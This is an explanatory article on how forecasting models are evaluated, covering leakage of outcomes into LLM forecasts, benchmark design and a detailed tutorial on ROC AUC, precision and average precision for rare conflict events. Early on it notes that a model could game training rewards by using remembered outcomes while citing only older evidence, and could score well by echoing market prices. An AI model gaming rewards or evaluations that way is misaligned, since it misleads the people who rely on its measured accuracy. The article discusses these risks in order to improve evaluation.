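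### Training models to respect a date

TimeSPEC needs repeated searches and several rounds of generation for every question. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) moved this work into training. The model lists its evidence with dates and generates several answers to each training question. If any answer makes claims based on evidence from after the as-of date, the rewards for all the answers depend only on how few such claims each contains. If none does, the rewards depend mainly on accuracy. Training took about six hours for each combination of model and task and reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%, with no overall loss of performance.

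This requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their leading models. It also has the same weakness as checking claims, possibly in a worse form. The training questions are about past events, so the model could earn rewards for accuracy by using remembered outcomes while citing only old evidence.

A model trained from scratch only on text from before a fixed date cannot remember what happened afterward, provided that the text is dated correctly. But each as-of date needs its own model, and the existing ones are small. Qian and colleagues tested three families of these models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models' accuracy was 25% to 30%, close to chance, even on facts from before their cutoffs. Researchers can learn little from models this weak about how well a leading model would forecast.

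### Old questions can reveal their own answers

A model can deduce the answers to some questions without any recall or search. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question appears in a set resolved by 2025, the answer must be "no". The early-settled positives in the conflict table cause the same problem. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

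Writing questions afterwards from news reports creates a different problem. The news mostly covers things that happened, so a question's details can reveal its answer. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even simple classifiers could use such patterns to answer over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

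The answers to a large set of questions can also depend on a few major events. Many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on the 2024 presidential election. A model that assumed the right winner would do very well on all of them and could easily rank first among many models tested. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing from several as-of dates, so that no single event decides the whole ranking.

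### Questions without an answer yet

The most reliable way to prevent a model from recalling outcomes is to record its forecasts before the events. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with questions from prediction markets and others generated from databases. As Epoch AI notes, the outcomes can't be in the training data because they aren't known yet. But a system has to wait 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard, and questions about events years away take far longer to resolve.

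The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. On market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the superforecasters last took part in 2024. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the two groups answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

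Live testing also doesn't prevent systems from copying human forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices supplied with the questions. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than those prices, and none had reliably beaten them after allowing for the number tested. A system could therefore get a good score on these questions by staying close to the price.

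Tao and colleagues hid the market prices from the models and found that every model did worse than the market. The market's Brier score was 0.176 just before the events, while the four models released before the questions opened scored between 0.217 and 0.244. All of them worked from saved search results, so a system that ran its own searches might have done better. Where the models trailed the market most, the researchers attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information missing from those results as to misreading the evidence.

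## What ROC AUC measures

The AUC summarises a model's test results without requiring a threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

### Drawing the curve

Suppose a model scores eight countries at the start of a year. Conflicts begin in three of them, which had scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The other five, with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, stay at peace.

If the threshold is above 0.9, the model flags no country. As the analyst lowers it, the model flags one more country each time the threshold passes a score. The true and false positive rates after each step are:

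| Score just flagged | Outcome | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | conflict | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | peace | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.6 | conflict | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.5 | peace | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 0.4 | conflict | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0.3 | peace | 1 | 3/5 |
| 0.2 | peace | 1 | 4/5 |
| 0.1 | peace | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve joins these points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The AUC is the area under this curve.

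The curve can be drawn on squared paper, in a rectangle three squares high, one for each conflict, and five squares wide, one for each peaceful country. The path starts at the bottom left corner and follows the list of scores from highest to lowest, moving one square up for a conflict and one square right for a peaceful country. It goes up, right, up, right, up, and then right three times. It has 12 of the 15 squares beneath it, so the AUC is 12/15, or 0.80. On a standard ROC plot both axes run from 0 to 1, which changes the shape of the rectangle but not the share of it under the path.

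### Why the area is a share of pairs

Each square on the paper stands for one pair of countries, the conflict country for its row and the peaceful country for its column. A square lies under the path if the path climbed through its row before crossing its column, which happens when the conflict country has the higher score. The number of squares under the path is therefore the number of pairs that the model put in the right order. The conflict country with a score of 0.9 ranks above all five peaceful countries, the one with 0.6 ranks above four, and the one with 0.4 ranks above three, so the model put 12 of the 15 pairs in the right order.

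A tie between a conflict country and a peaceful one counts as half. If the peaceful country that scored 0.5 had scored 0.6, it would have tied with a conflict country, and the threshold would have passed both at once. The path would then cut diagonally across one square, leaving half of it underneath. The total would be 11.5 out of 15, and the AUC about 0.77.

For m positives with scores s₁ to sₘ and n negatives with scores t₁ to tₙ, the definition is:

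AUC = (1/mn) × the sum of S(sᵢ, tⱼ) over all m × n pairs

S is 1 if sᵢ is greater than tⱼ, ½ if they are equal, and 0 if sᵢ is smaller.

The area under the curve also equals the share of pairs in which the positive scores higher when the population is too large to draw as squares. If we set the threshold at one negative's score, the true positive rate is the chance that a random positive scores higher than that negative. Averaging this rate over all negatives gives the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. This average is also the area under the curve, because every negative takes up the same width on the horizontal axis.

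The AUC is therefore also the average true positive rate across all false positive rates, weighted equally. In the example, the five columns have heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.80. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) lists an equivalent interpretation, which it calls more useful-sounding: the average accuracy on positives across a uniform range of accuracy on negatives.

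### The Mann-Whitney statistic

Statisticians already counted such pairs in the Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than values in another. Its statistic U is the number of pairs in which the value from the first group is higher, with ties counting half. For the eight countries, U is 12, and dividing it by the number of pairs gives the AUC.

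This link provides a quick way to calculate the AUC. The scores are ranked from 1 for the lowest to 8 for the highest. The three conflict countries have ranks 8, 6 and 4, which add up to 18. The lowest possible total for three countries is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and U is the difference, 18 − 6 = 12. The earlier invented test, with 100 conflicts among 10,000 country-months, has 990,000 pairs, but a computer only has to sort 10,000 scores.

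The pair interpretation comes from experiments on perception. An observer compares two stimuli, one with only noise and one with noise plus a signal, and says which contains the signal. Green and Swets showed in the 1960s that the area under the ROC curve equals the observer's chance of answering correctly. Bamber's *The area above the ordinal dominance graph* (1975) connected this probability with the Mann-Whitney statistic.

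Hanley and McNeil (1982), *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained these results to radiologists. In its example, a reader rated CT scans of 109 patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of these patients, 51 had a disease and 58 did not, which makes 2,958 pairs. The reader gave the diseased patient the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, the same rating in 310 and a lower one in 161. Counting ties as half, the proportion of pairs ranked correctly is 0.893, exactly the area under the curve drawn by joining the points with straight lines. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911, and the two areas differ because a five-point scale produces many ties. Hanley and McNeil also stress that the proof requires no assumption about the shape of the two score distributions, so the same interpretation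 applies to the scores of any forecasting model.

### Reference points and rescaling

If the scores contain no information about the outcome, a random positive is as likely to score below a random negative as above it, and the AUC is 0.5. In a small test, chance will usually move the AUC somewhat above or below 0.5. An AUC of 1 means every positive scores higher than every negative, so some threshold separates them. An AUC below 0.5 means positives score below negatives more often than above them, and reversing the scores would turn an AUC of 0.2 into 0.8.

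A forecaster who always answers "no" also has an AUC of 0.5, because she gives every case the same score and so every pair is a tie. When forecasts are plain yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate. For Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884, these are 0.55 and 0.97, which gives an AUC of 0.76. Finley's accuracy was lower than that of someone who never forecast a tornado, but his AUC is much higher.

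Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the AUC unchanged. Squaring the eight scores turns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.81, 0.64 and 0.36, and the same 12 pairs remain in order. Halving the original scores doesn't change the AUC either, but the highest score is then 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, show this with 5,000 simulated cases and three versions of the same forecasts. The probabilities were accurate in one version, too close to 50% in another, and too close to 0% or 100% in the third. All three versions had an AUC of 0.825, even though two were badly calibrated. *LxCIM* (2025), which proposes another rank-based measure, notes that such results are hard to relate to actual decisions because they ignore the size of the scores.

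The scale of the scores doesn't affect the AUC as long as every case is scored on the same scale. With a rolling origin, a different fitted model scores each year. If the 2023 model generally gives lower scores than the 2022 model, pooling the two years can change how cases from one year rank against cases from the other, which can change the AUC.

### Changes in the base rate

If each of the five peaceful countries had nine exact copies, there would be 50 negatives and 150 pairs, 120 of them in order. The AUC would still be 0.80, but the base rate would fall from 38% to 6%. The true positive rate depends only on the positives and the false positive rate only on the negatives, so changing the proportion of the two groups does not move any point on the curve.

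Baygin and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. They began with 100 positives and 100 negatives and repeated each negative until there were 9,900. The base rate fell from 50% to 1%, and the AUC stayed at 0.866. In practice, analysts more often drop negatives at random to save computing time, which leaves the AUC approximately the same. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) states the exact condition, which is that the distributions of scores within the positives and within the negatives must both stay the same.

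Copying or sampling rows meets this condition by design or very nearly. When the base rate changes between real years, whatever caused the change may also alter the scores. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, therefore warn against expecting ROC results to hold when the base rate changes. They say the results are likely to fail when the features are causes of the outcome, or when the positives or negatives consist of several subgroups whose numbers change at different rates.

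Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, consider this criticism overstated, because in many problems the outcome causes the features. For example, an infection causes fever and coughing. During an epidemic more people are infected, but unless the organism mutates, infected people have the same symptoms as before, and so do healthy people. The ROC curve therefore stays the same even though the base rate rises. They concede the point about subgroups, giving the example of phone fraud, where both fraudsters and honest customers include several groups that behave differently.

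The infection example is about diagnosis, where the disease is already present when the doctor records the symptoms. In forecasting, the features come before the event and often help to cause it, or share a cause with it. So Webb and Ting's warning seems more relevant to forecasting than the reply to it.

A lending example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a bank's model divides borrowers into a safe group, in which 1% default, and a risky group, in which 10% default. These rates stay the same every year, so the model remains equally accurate about each borrower. In a recession, however, many safe borrowers lose their jobs and become risky.

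| | Normal year | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Safe borrowers | 1,000 | 200 |
| Risky borrowers | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Defaults | 110 | 182 |
| Base rate | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.55 |

The AUC falls because the borrowers have become more alike. The share of pairs in which both borrowers are risky rises from 43% in the normal year to 88% in the recession, and each of these pairs is a tie. An analyst who saw only the two AUCs might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped working.

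Medical researchers, who usually call the AUC the c-statistic, have observed the effect of this mix of cases in real data. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* reports a comparison of several studies of one heart disease model, in which the AUC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. Patients aged 40 to 80 are easier to rank than patients who are all about 60.

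Conversely, a model can weaken on later years while its AUC holds steady. According to *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, the AUC on new patients depends both on how varied the patients are and on whether the model's weights are still correct. The study examined a statistical test that uses the change in AUC to judge whether two populations differ, and the test found no difference when the new patients were more varied but the features had weaker effects.

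Studies of diagnostic tests provide further evidence that the rates within each group are not fixed. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in a large sample of studies that the true positive rate and the false positive rate both tended to be higher where the disease was more common. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe how both rates tend to be lower when tests developed in high-risk groups are used on people at lower risk. The AUC doesn't necessarily change much, though. Lowering a threshold also raises both rates, so the results from different settings could be different points on roughly the same curve.

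### What an AUC of 0.80 does not mean

People often read an AUC of 0.80 as 80% accuracy. In the eight-country example, accuracy is never above 75%, whatever the threshold. The first three columns below give some of the other figures that people confuse with the AUC:

| Countries flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 75% | 100% | 33% | 0.80 |
| Top three | 75% | 67% | 67% | 0.80 |
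| Top five | 75% | 60% | 100% | 0.80 |

Accuracy can be lower or higher than AUC. In the simulation by Baygin and colleagues, the AUC was 0.825 and the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 76.9%. A model that always predicts "no" for a rare event has an accuracy far above its AUC.

The AUC compares a case known to be positive with one known to be negative. Someone who receives a warning about a country doesn't know which kind it is, so an AUC of 0.80 doesn't mean that a flagged case has an 80% chance of turning out positive. That chance is called precision. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two groups of patients with the same 100 positives, one with 100 negatives and the other with 1,900. The AUC is 0.934 in both, but at any given threshold the second group produces 19 times as many false alarms for the same number of correct ones.

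Recall, the share of events the model catches, depends on the threshold. In the example it can be 33%, 67% or 100%, so a third mistake is to take the AUC to mean that the model catches 80% of events. The AUC is the average recall across all false positive rates, including rates that no user would accept.

An AUC of 0.80 is 60% of the way from a useless model to a perfect one, not 80%, because a useless model has an AUC of 0.5. Lenders often report the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1. It is 0 for uninformative scores, 1 for a perfect ranking, and 0.60 for the eight countries.

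### Comparing rankings before choosing a threshold

The AUC is most useful for comparing models on the same cases before anyone has chosen a threshold or decided how serious each kind of error is. A research team may have to choose between two conflict models before it knows whether the users will be a ministry that can investigate three countries a month or an aid agency that can watch thirty. Hanley and McNeil defend the measure on similar grounds. They acknowledge that it leaves out the real proportion of diseased patients and the seriousness of errors, but they think it important to keep an imaging method's ability to tell diseased patients from others separate from the decisions that people make with it.

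Both models should score the same cases, because otherwise one may have been tested on easier years. Even on the same cases, two models can have the same AUC and suit different users. Suppose a second model ranks the same eight countries with two conflicts first, then three peaceful countries, the third conflict, and the last two peaceful countries. It also puts 12 of 15 pairs in the right order, so its AUC is 0.80. A ministry that can investigate only two countries would find two conflicts with this model but only one with the first. An agency that must not miss any conflict would have to watch six countries with this model but only five with the first.

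## Why a high AUC can go with mostly false alarms

A model can rank cases well and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. When an event is rare, even a small share of the negatives can outnumber all the positives. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the true and false positive rates, each of which is a share of one group, regardless of the group's size.

### From the two rates to precision

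Let π be the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Flagged positives make up a share π × TPR of all rows, and flagged negatives make up a share (1 − π) × FPR. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

In the invented early-warning test, the model flagged 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. The table keeps those rates and the total of 10,000 rows but varies the base rate.

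| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 88.9% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47.1% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, only about one warning in 126 is correct. The AUC is the same in all four rows, as long as the distribution of scores within each group stays the same.

The formula is easier to use with odds. Multiplying the odds of an event before the warning by TPR/FPR, called the likelihood ratio, gives the odds after it. The ratio here is 8, so at a base rate of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 before the warning and 8 to 99 after it, which is a probability of 8/107, or 7.5%.

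For at least half the warnings to be right at this base rate, the likelihood ratio must be at least 99. Even a model that catches every conflict then needs a false positive rate of about 1% or less. So every threshold with a precision of 50% or more lies in the leftmost 1% or so of the ROC plot, which contributes at most about 0.01 to the AUC. Suppose a model ranks 198 peaceful country-months as the riskiest, then all 100 conflicts, then the other 9,702 peaceful country-months. Its AUC is 0.98, but no threshold gives a precision above 34%.

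### Predicting violence before trial

Courts in the United States use risk tools on more than a million defendants a year to help decide whom to hold before trial. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies the odds calculation to these tools. In most jurisdictions, police arrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before their trial. If α is the precision wanted from a "high risk" label, the likelihood ratio must satisfy:

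TPR/FPR ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

| Base rate | Ratio needed for 25% precision | Ratio needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 |

Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios of about 2 to 6. The most direct evidence comes from 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, scored by a tool called COMPAS. It labeled 39.6% of those whom police later arrested for violence "high risk", and 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3. The data used a broader definition of violence, which raised the base rate to 17.3%. Precision was 47%, but it would be 12% with the same ratio and a base rate of 3%.

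Rescaling the scores can't raise these figures if it keeps defendants in the same order, because the matching threshold still flags the same people.

The inequality is a rearrangement of Bayes' theorem and holds for any tool. The claim that real tools fall far short of satisfying it depends on several assumptions. The projection from 17.3% to 3% assumes that the true and false positive rates stay the same for a narrower outcome, which is doubtful for the reasons Webb and Ting gave. The data also cover only released defendants. If judges detain the most dangerous people, the base rate among all defendants is higher, but Pollanen calculates that a base rate of 6%, double the projected 3%, would still require a ratio of about 16.

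A tool's likelihood ratio also depends on its threshold, so a court could probably get a better ratio by reserving the label for the few highest scores. Pollanen accepts this for one widely used tool, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66, but argues that the label would then cover very few people and miss most of the violence. The "wall" is therefore a limit on what these tools achieve at useful thresholds, and a stricter threshold might still pass it. The 50% target is also a choice, based on an analogy with the civil-law standard of "more likely than not".

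Precision can differ between groups even when their base rates are equal. Many tools count recorded risk factors such as earlier arrests, and heavier policing adds to these counts for people who would not commit violence. This raises the false positive rate for the more heavily policed group, which lowers precision. In the Broward data, the false positive rate was 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants. This fits the explanation, but Pollanen doesn't claim it proves that policing caused the difference.

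### Two models with the same AUC

The AUC also doesn't show where in the ranking a model's errors lie, as in the example of the two eight-country models. The difference between models can be much larger when events are rare. Suppose two models score the same 10,000 country-months, 100 of which are conflicts. Model A ranks 80 conflicts above every peaceful country-month and the other 20 below all of them. Model B ranks 1,980 peaceful country-months first, then all 100 conflicts, then the other 7,920 peaceful country-months.

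Model A orders 80 × 9,900 pairs correctly, and model B orders 100 × 7,920 correctly. Each total is 792,000 of the 990,000 pairs, so both models have an AUC of 0.80. But the top 100 cases contain 80 conflicts under model A and none under model B.

A ministry with few investigators would therefore want model A. An agency that must not miss any conflict would want model B, since it could catch them all by watching 2,080 country-months. With model A, it would have to watch all 10,000 because 20 conflicts are at the very bottom of the ranking.

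### Measures for the top of the list

Precision at k is the share of positives among the k highest-scoring cases. It suits users who know how many cases they can handle. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025) reports a result of this kind for VIEWS, which correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. These results are hard to judge without a comparison to a list of the previous year's deadliest countries, which would probably do well too because major wars often last for years.

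The highest possible precision at k depends on the number of events. The Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* defines the top 30 countries in the project's ranking as high-risk. In the 2019–20 assessment, *Countries at risk for mass killings 2019 2020*, the average two-year risk was between 2% and 3%, which means three to five new mass killings among 162 countries. Even a perfect ranking would therefore put about 25 false alarms in the top 30. The list can still be useful because the project offers it as a starting point for further analysis, and the effort of examining a country more closely is small compared with the harm of a mass killing.

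One way to avoid this ceiling is to set k equal to the number of positives. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for classifying rare cases, does this with credit card transactions. Fraud makes up 0.17% of them, so the method flags the top 0.17%. Precision and recall are then equal, because the number of flagged transactions equals the number of frauds.

Average precision doesn't require a choice of k. If there are no ties, the analyst goes down the list, notes the precision at each positive, and averages these values. In the eight-country example, the conflicts were in first, third and fifth place, where precision was 1, 2/3 and 3/5, so the average precision is 0.76. The second model in that example put them first, second and sixth. Its average precision is 0.83, although both models had an AUC of 0.80. With ties, the formula is:

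Average precision = the sum of (Rₘ − Rₘ₋₁) × Pₘ over all distinct scores, from highest to lowest

Here Pₘ and Rₘ are the precision and recall when the threshold is at the m-th distinct score, and R₀ is 0. Average precision is useful for comparisons when the top of the list matters most but users will work with lists of different lengths.

Partial AUC is the area under only part of the ROC curve, usually the part with low false positive rates. If an agency can't accept a false positive rate above 10%, the analyst measures the area from 0 to 0.10 and divides it by 0.10. The result is the average recall over that range. The main weakness of partial AUC is that when two curves cross, the choice of range can determine which model scores higher. If the agency instead requires a recall of at least 80%, the analyst can measure only the area above that level, where model B is better than model A.

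| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision in the top 100 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Average precision | 0.80 | 0.025 |
| Partial AUC, false positive rate up to 0.10, rescaled | 0.80 | 0 |
| Cases to flag to catch every conflict | 10,000 | 2,080 |

None of these measures guarantees that false alarms stay below a chosen share of all alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve for this reason. It proposes a measure based on the highest recall a model can reach while keeping the share of false alarms under a limit. With a limit of 50%, model A can catch 80% of the conflicts and model B can catch none.

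### Reading an average precision

A random ranking has an AUC of about 0.5 whatever the base rate, but its average precision is close to the base rate. An average precision of 0.30 is therefore poor if half the cases are positive but very good if only one in 200 is.

Baygin and colleagues showed this by repeating each negative 99 times. The AUC stayed at 0.866, but average precision fell from 0.884 at a base rate of 50% to 0.354 at 1%, because each false positive had become 99.

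Some papers, including *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), divide average precision by the base rate to show the improvement over chance. By that calculation, Baygin and colleagues' result rises from 1.8 times chance at the higher base rate to 35 times chance at the lower one. But the ratio doesn't make results at different base rates comparable either, because its maximum is 2 when half the cases are positive and 100 when 1% are.

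*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of detecting a rare heart condition, points out that a perfect ranking has an average precision of 1 at any base rate, however low. The study uses average precision to choose between models because a screening tool operates on the highest-ranked cases, but it also reports the AUC.

### Is AUC wrong for rare events?

Researchers often recommend average precision over AUC when positives are rare. Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, make this case for political science. They consider the ROC curve suitable for balanced outcomes such as voter turnout but "generally inappropriate" for rare events. Of more than a million wars that could have broken out between two states since 1816, fewer than 1,000 did. They argue that a model that always forecasts peace would score well on the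 ROC curve because its forecasts would nearly always be right.

That example confuses AUC with accuracy. Such a model has a very high accuracy but an AUC of only 0.5, like the forecaster who always answers "no".

Their better argument is that, with so many negatives, the false positive rate stays tiny at all but the lowest thresholds. In their best model of conflict between states, most of the area under the ROC curve came from a stretch that depended on fewer than ten cases. The AUC therefore mostly measured how the model would perform at thresholds that flag huge numbers of peaceful pairs of states.

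McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule. Their first theorem expresses both measures as averages over the positives. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, FPR(t) the share of negatives that score above it, and F(t) the share of all cases that score above it. E is the average over positives:

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

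Average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t)/F(t)]

Each negative that ranks above a given positive lowers the AUC by the same amount. Average precision divides by F(t), which gives errors more weight at the top of the list, where the model has flagged few cases. Under model B, about 20% of negatives score above each conflict, so the AUC is 0.80. But nearly all the cases above each conflict are negatives, so average precision is close to zero.

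The second theorem concerns single mistakes. A mistake is a negative directly above a positive in the ranking, and swapping the two corrects it. If fᵢ is the model after the correction of mistake i, and mistake j has higher scores than mistake i, the theorem states:

AUC(fᵢ) = AUC(fⱼ)

Average precision(fᵢ) < Average precision(fⱼ)

The first eight-country model makes two such mistakes. It ranks a peaceful country second, above a conflict in third, and another peaceful country fourth, above a conflict in fifth. Correcting either mistake raises the AUC from 12/15 to 13/15, but correcting the upper one raises average precision by 0.11 and correcting the lower one raises it by 0.05.

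The inequality for average precision has exceptions, although the theorem doesn't mention any. Suppose a ranked list of ten cases has four negatives, then four positives, one negative and one positive. Swapping the fourth and fifth cases raises the precision at the first positive from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.05. Swapping the last two cases raises the precision at the last positive from 5/10 to 5/9, a larger gain of 0.056, even though the mistake is lower in the list. Such exceptions require precision to rise further down the list. For rare events it usually falls, so the theorem is a good guide in practice.

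Neither theorem requires positives to be rare. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter to the user. They recommend average precision when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for costly trials. They recommend the AUC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and for early cancer screening, where the worst mistake is giving a sick patient a low score.

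The advice on screening is less convincing than the rest. Average precision gives these patients the least weight, but the AUC gives them no extra weight either. Recall measured at the number of patients the clinic can follow up, or a partial AUC limited to high recall, would suit screening better.

### Groups with different base rates

Average precision can also favour one group of cases over another. Suppose events are much rarer in group 0 than in group 1, and the model's probabilities for group 0 are accurate. McDermott and colleagues' third theorem concerns the mistake whose correction would raise average precision the most:

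As the base rate in group 0 approaches 0, P(both cases in that mistake belong to group 1) approaches 1

Average precision can favor a high-risk group over a low-risk one because it gives the most weight to corrections at the top of the list, which cases from the low-risk group rarely reach. Simulations also showed this effect with two groups whose base rates were 5% and 1%. The researchers repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking and kept the version with the best overall score. Selecting by AUC improved the ranking within both groups, while selecting by average precision improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group.

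The evidence from real data is weaker. On four public datasets, with groups defined by sex and race, the results were mixed where the groups' base rates were similar. Average precision favoured the higher-rate group more strongly as the difference in base rates grew, but none of the differences was as large as in the simulations. The theorem also makes the strong assumption that probabilities in group 0 are accurate.

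Mueller and Rauh found that new outbreaks of conflict are far more common just after a conflict than after years of peace. A team that selects models by average precision on all countries together will therefore probably choose one that is good at ranking countries just out of war. To warn of conflict in long-peaceful countries, the team should calculate average precision for those countries separately.

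### What each side establishes

Cranmer and Desmarais are right that a high AUC for a rare event is little evidence that warnings will be correct, but they don't show that rarity makes the AUC a bad way to compare rankings. In response to complaints about misleadingly high AUCs, McDermott and colleagues argue that a measure for comparing models should be judged by whether it rewards the right improvements, not by how high it is. This is a good answer for a researcher choosing between two models, but a ministry deciding whether to rely on one still needs to know how often its warnings will be correct.

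The two positions often lead to the same choice. When events are rare, users can usually act on only a small share of cases, so they need the highest-ranked cases to be right. The rule "use average precision for rare events" then gives the right answer, but the reason is the users' limited capacity rather than the rarity itself. The rule fails for the agency that must not miss any conflict, however rare conflicts are.

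Many researchers seem to follow the rule without checking its basis. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed average precision was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common wrong citation was to a paper arguing that the precision-recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve. A curve shows the results at every threshold, so a reader can look up the relevant part, which isn't possible with only the area under the curve.

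### What conflict forecasters report

Conflict forecasters have mostly adopted average precision as their main measure and report the AUC beside it. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) does this, explaining that performance has more than one dimension. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) does too, and is a good example of the two measures diverging. It compares a neural network, HydraNet, with the 2020 version of VIEWS and a rule that predicts no change. The forecasts cover squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres in Africa for each month from 2016 to 2018. About 0.5% of the cases are positive.

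| Type of violence | Measure | No change | VIEWS | HydraNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a government | Average precision | 0.13 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| | AUC | 0.62 | 0.921 | 0.907 |
| Between other armed groups | Average precision | 0.04 | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| | AUC | 0.53 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Against civilians | Average precision | 0.06 | 0.138 | 0.162 |
| | AUC | 0.61 | 0.900 | 0.884 |

HydraNet has the higher average precision for all three types of violence, but VIEWS has the higher AUC for two of them. Von der Maase tuned HydraNet mainly for average precision, which may partly explain the difference. The paper's claim of the best performance so far on every task depends on the measure used.

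A high AUC can mean little for users. For fighting between other armed groups, VIEWS had an AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.53 for the no-change rule, but its average precision was only 0.047, compared with 0.04. VIEWS was much better than the rule at separating violent places from peaceful ones overall, but hardly better at filling the top of its list with places where violence occurred.

HydraNet's average precision for violence involving a government fell as it forecast further ahead, from about 0.6 at the start of the 36 months to below 0.25 at the end, while its AUC stayed relatively high. A reader who saw only the AUC would have underestimated how much less useful the later warnings were.

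Some forecasters now predict the number of deaths from conflict instead of treating conflict as a yes-or-no event. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes the VIEWS prediction challenge, in which entrants assign probabilities to a range of possible death tolls. The organisers' main measure is the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual number of deaths. Unlike AUC and average precision, it distinguishes a forecast of ten deaths from a forecast of a thousand.

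## Which comparisons make up the AUC

The AUC counts every pair of a positive and a negative equally, however easy the two cases are to tell apart. In a test on all the world's countries, many pairs consist of a country on the brink of war and an easy negative like Norway, and anyone could rank those correctly. A country that has just ended a war and stays at peace is a hard negative, because it looks much like the countries where war breaks out again.

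Suppose a share e of the negatives are so easy that every positive scores above all of them, and the model's AUC on the remaining negatives is A. Then:

AUC = e + (1 − e) × A

If nine in ten negatives are easy and the model does no better than chance on the rest, A is 0.5 and the AUC is 0.95. Adding more obviously safe cases to the test would raise the AUC further without any change to the model. Copying every negative nine times, as in the eight-country example, did not raise the AUC because it kept the same mix of easy and hard negatives.

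### A fixed list of twenty countries

The invented early-warning test covers 200 countries over 50 months, with 100 conflict onsets. Suppose 20 of the countries account for 80 of the onsets, and a model gives these 20 a score of 1 every month and the other 180 a score of 0. Each country's score stays the same throughout, so the scores contain no information about when a conflict will begin.

| | Conflict began | No conflict began |
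|---|---|---|
| 20 listed countries | 80 | 920 |
| 180 other countries | 20 | 8,980 |

The model ranks 80 × 8,980 = 718,400 pairs correctly. Another 253,200 pairs are ties and count half, which brings the total to 845,000. Dividing by all 990,000 pairs gives an AUC of about 0.85.

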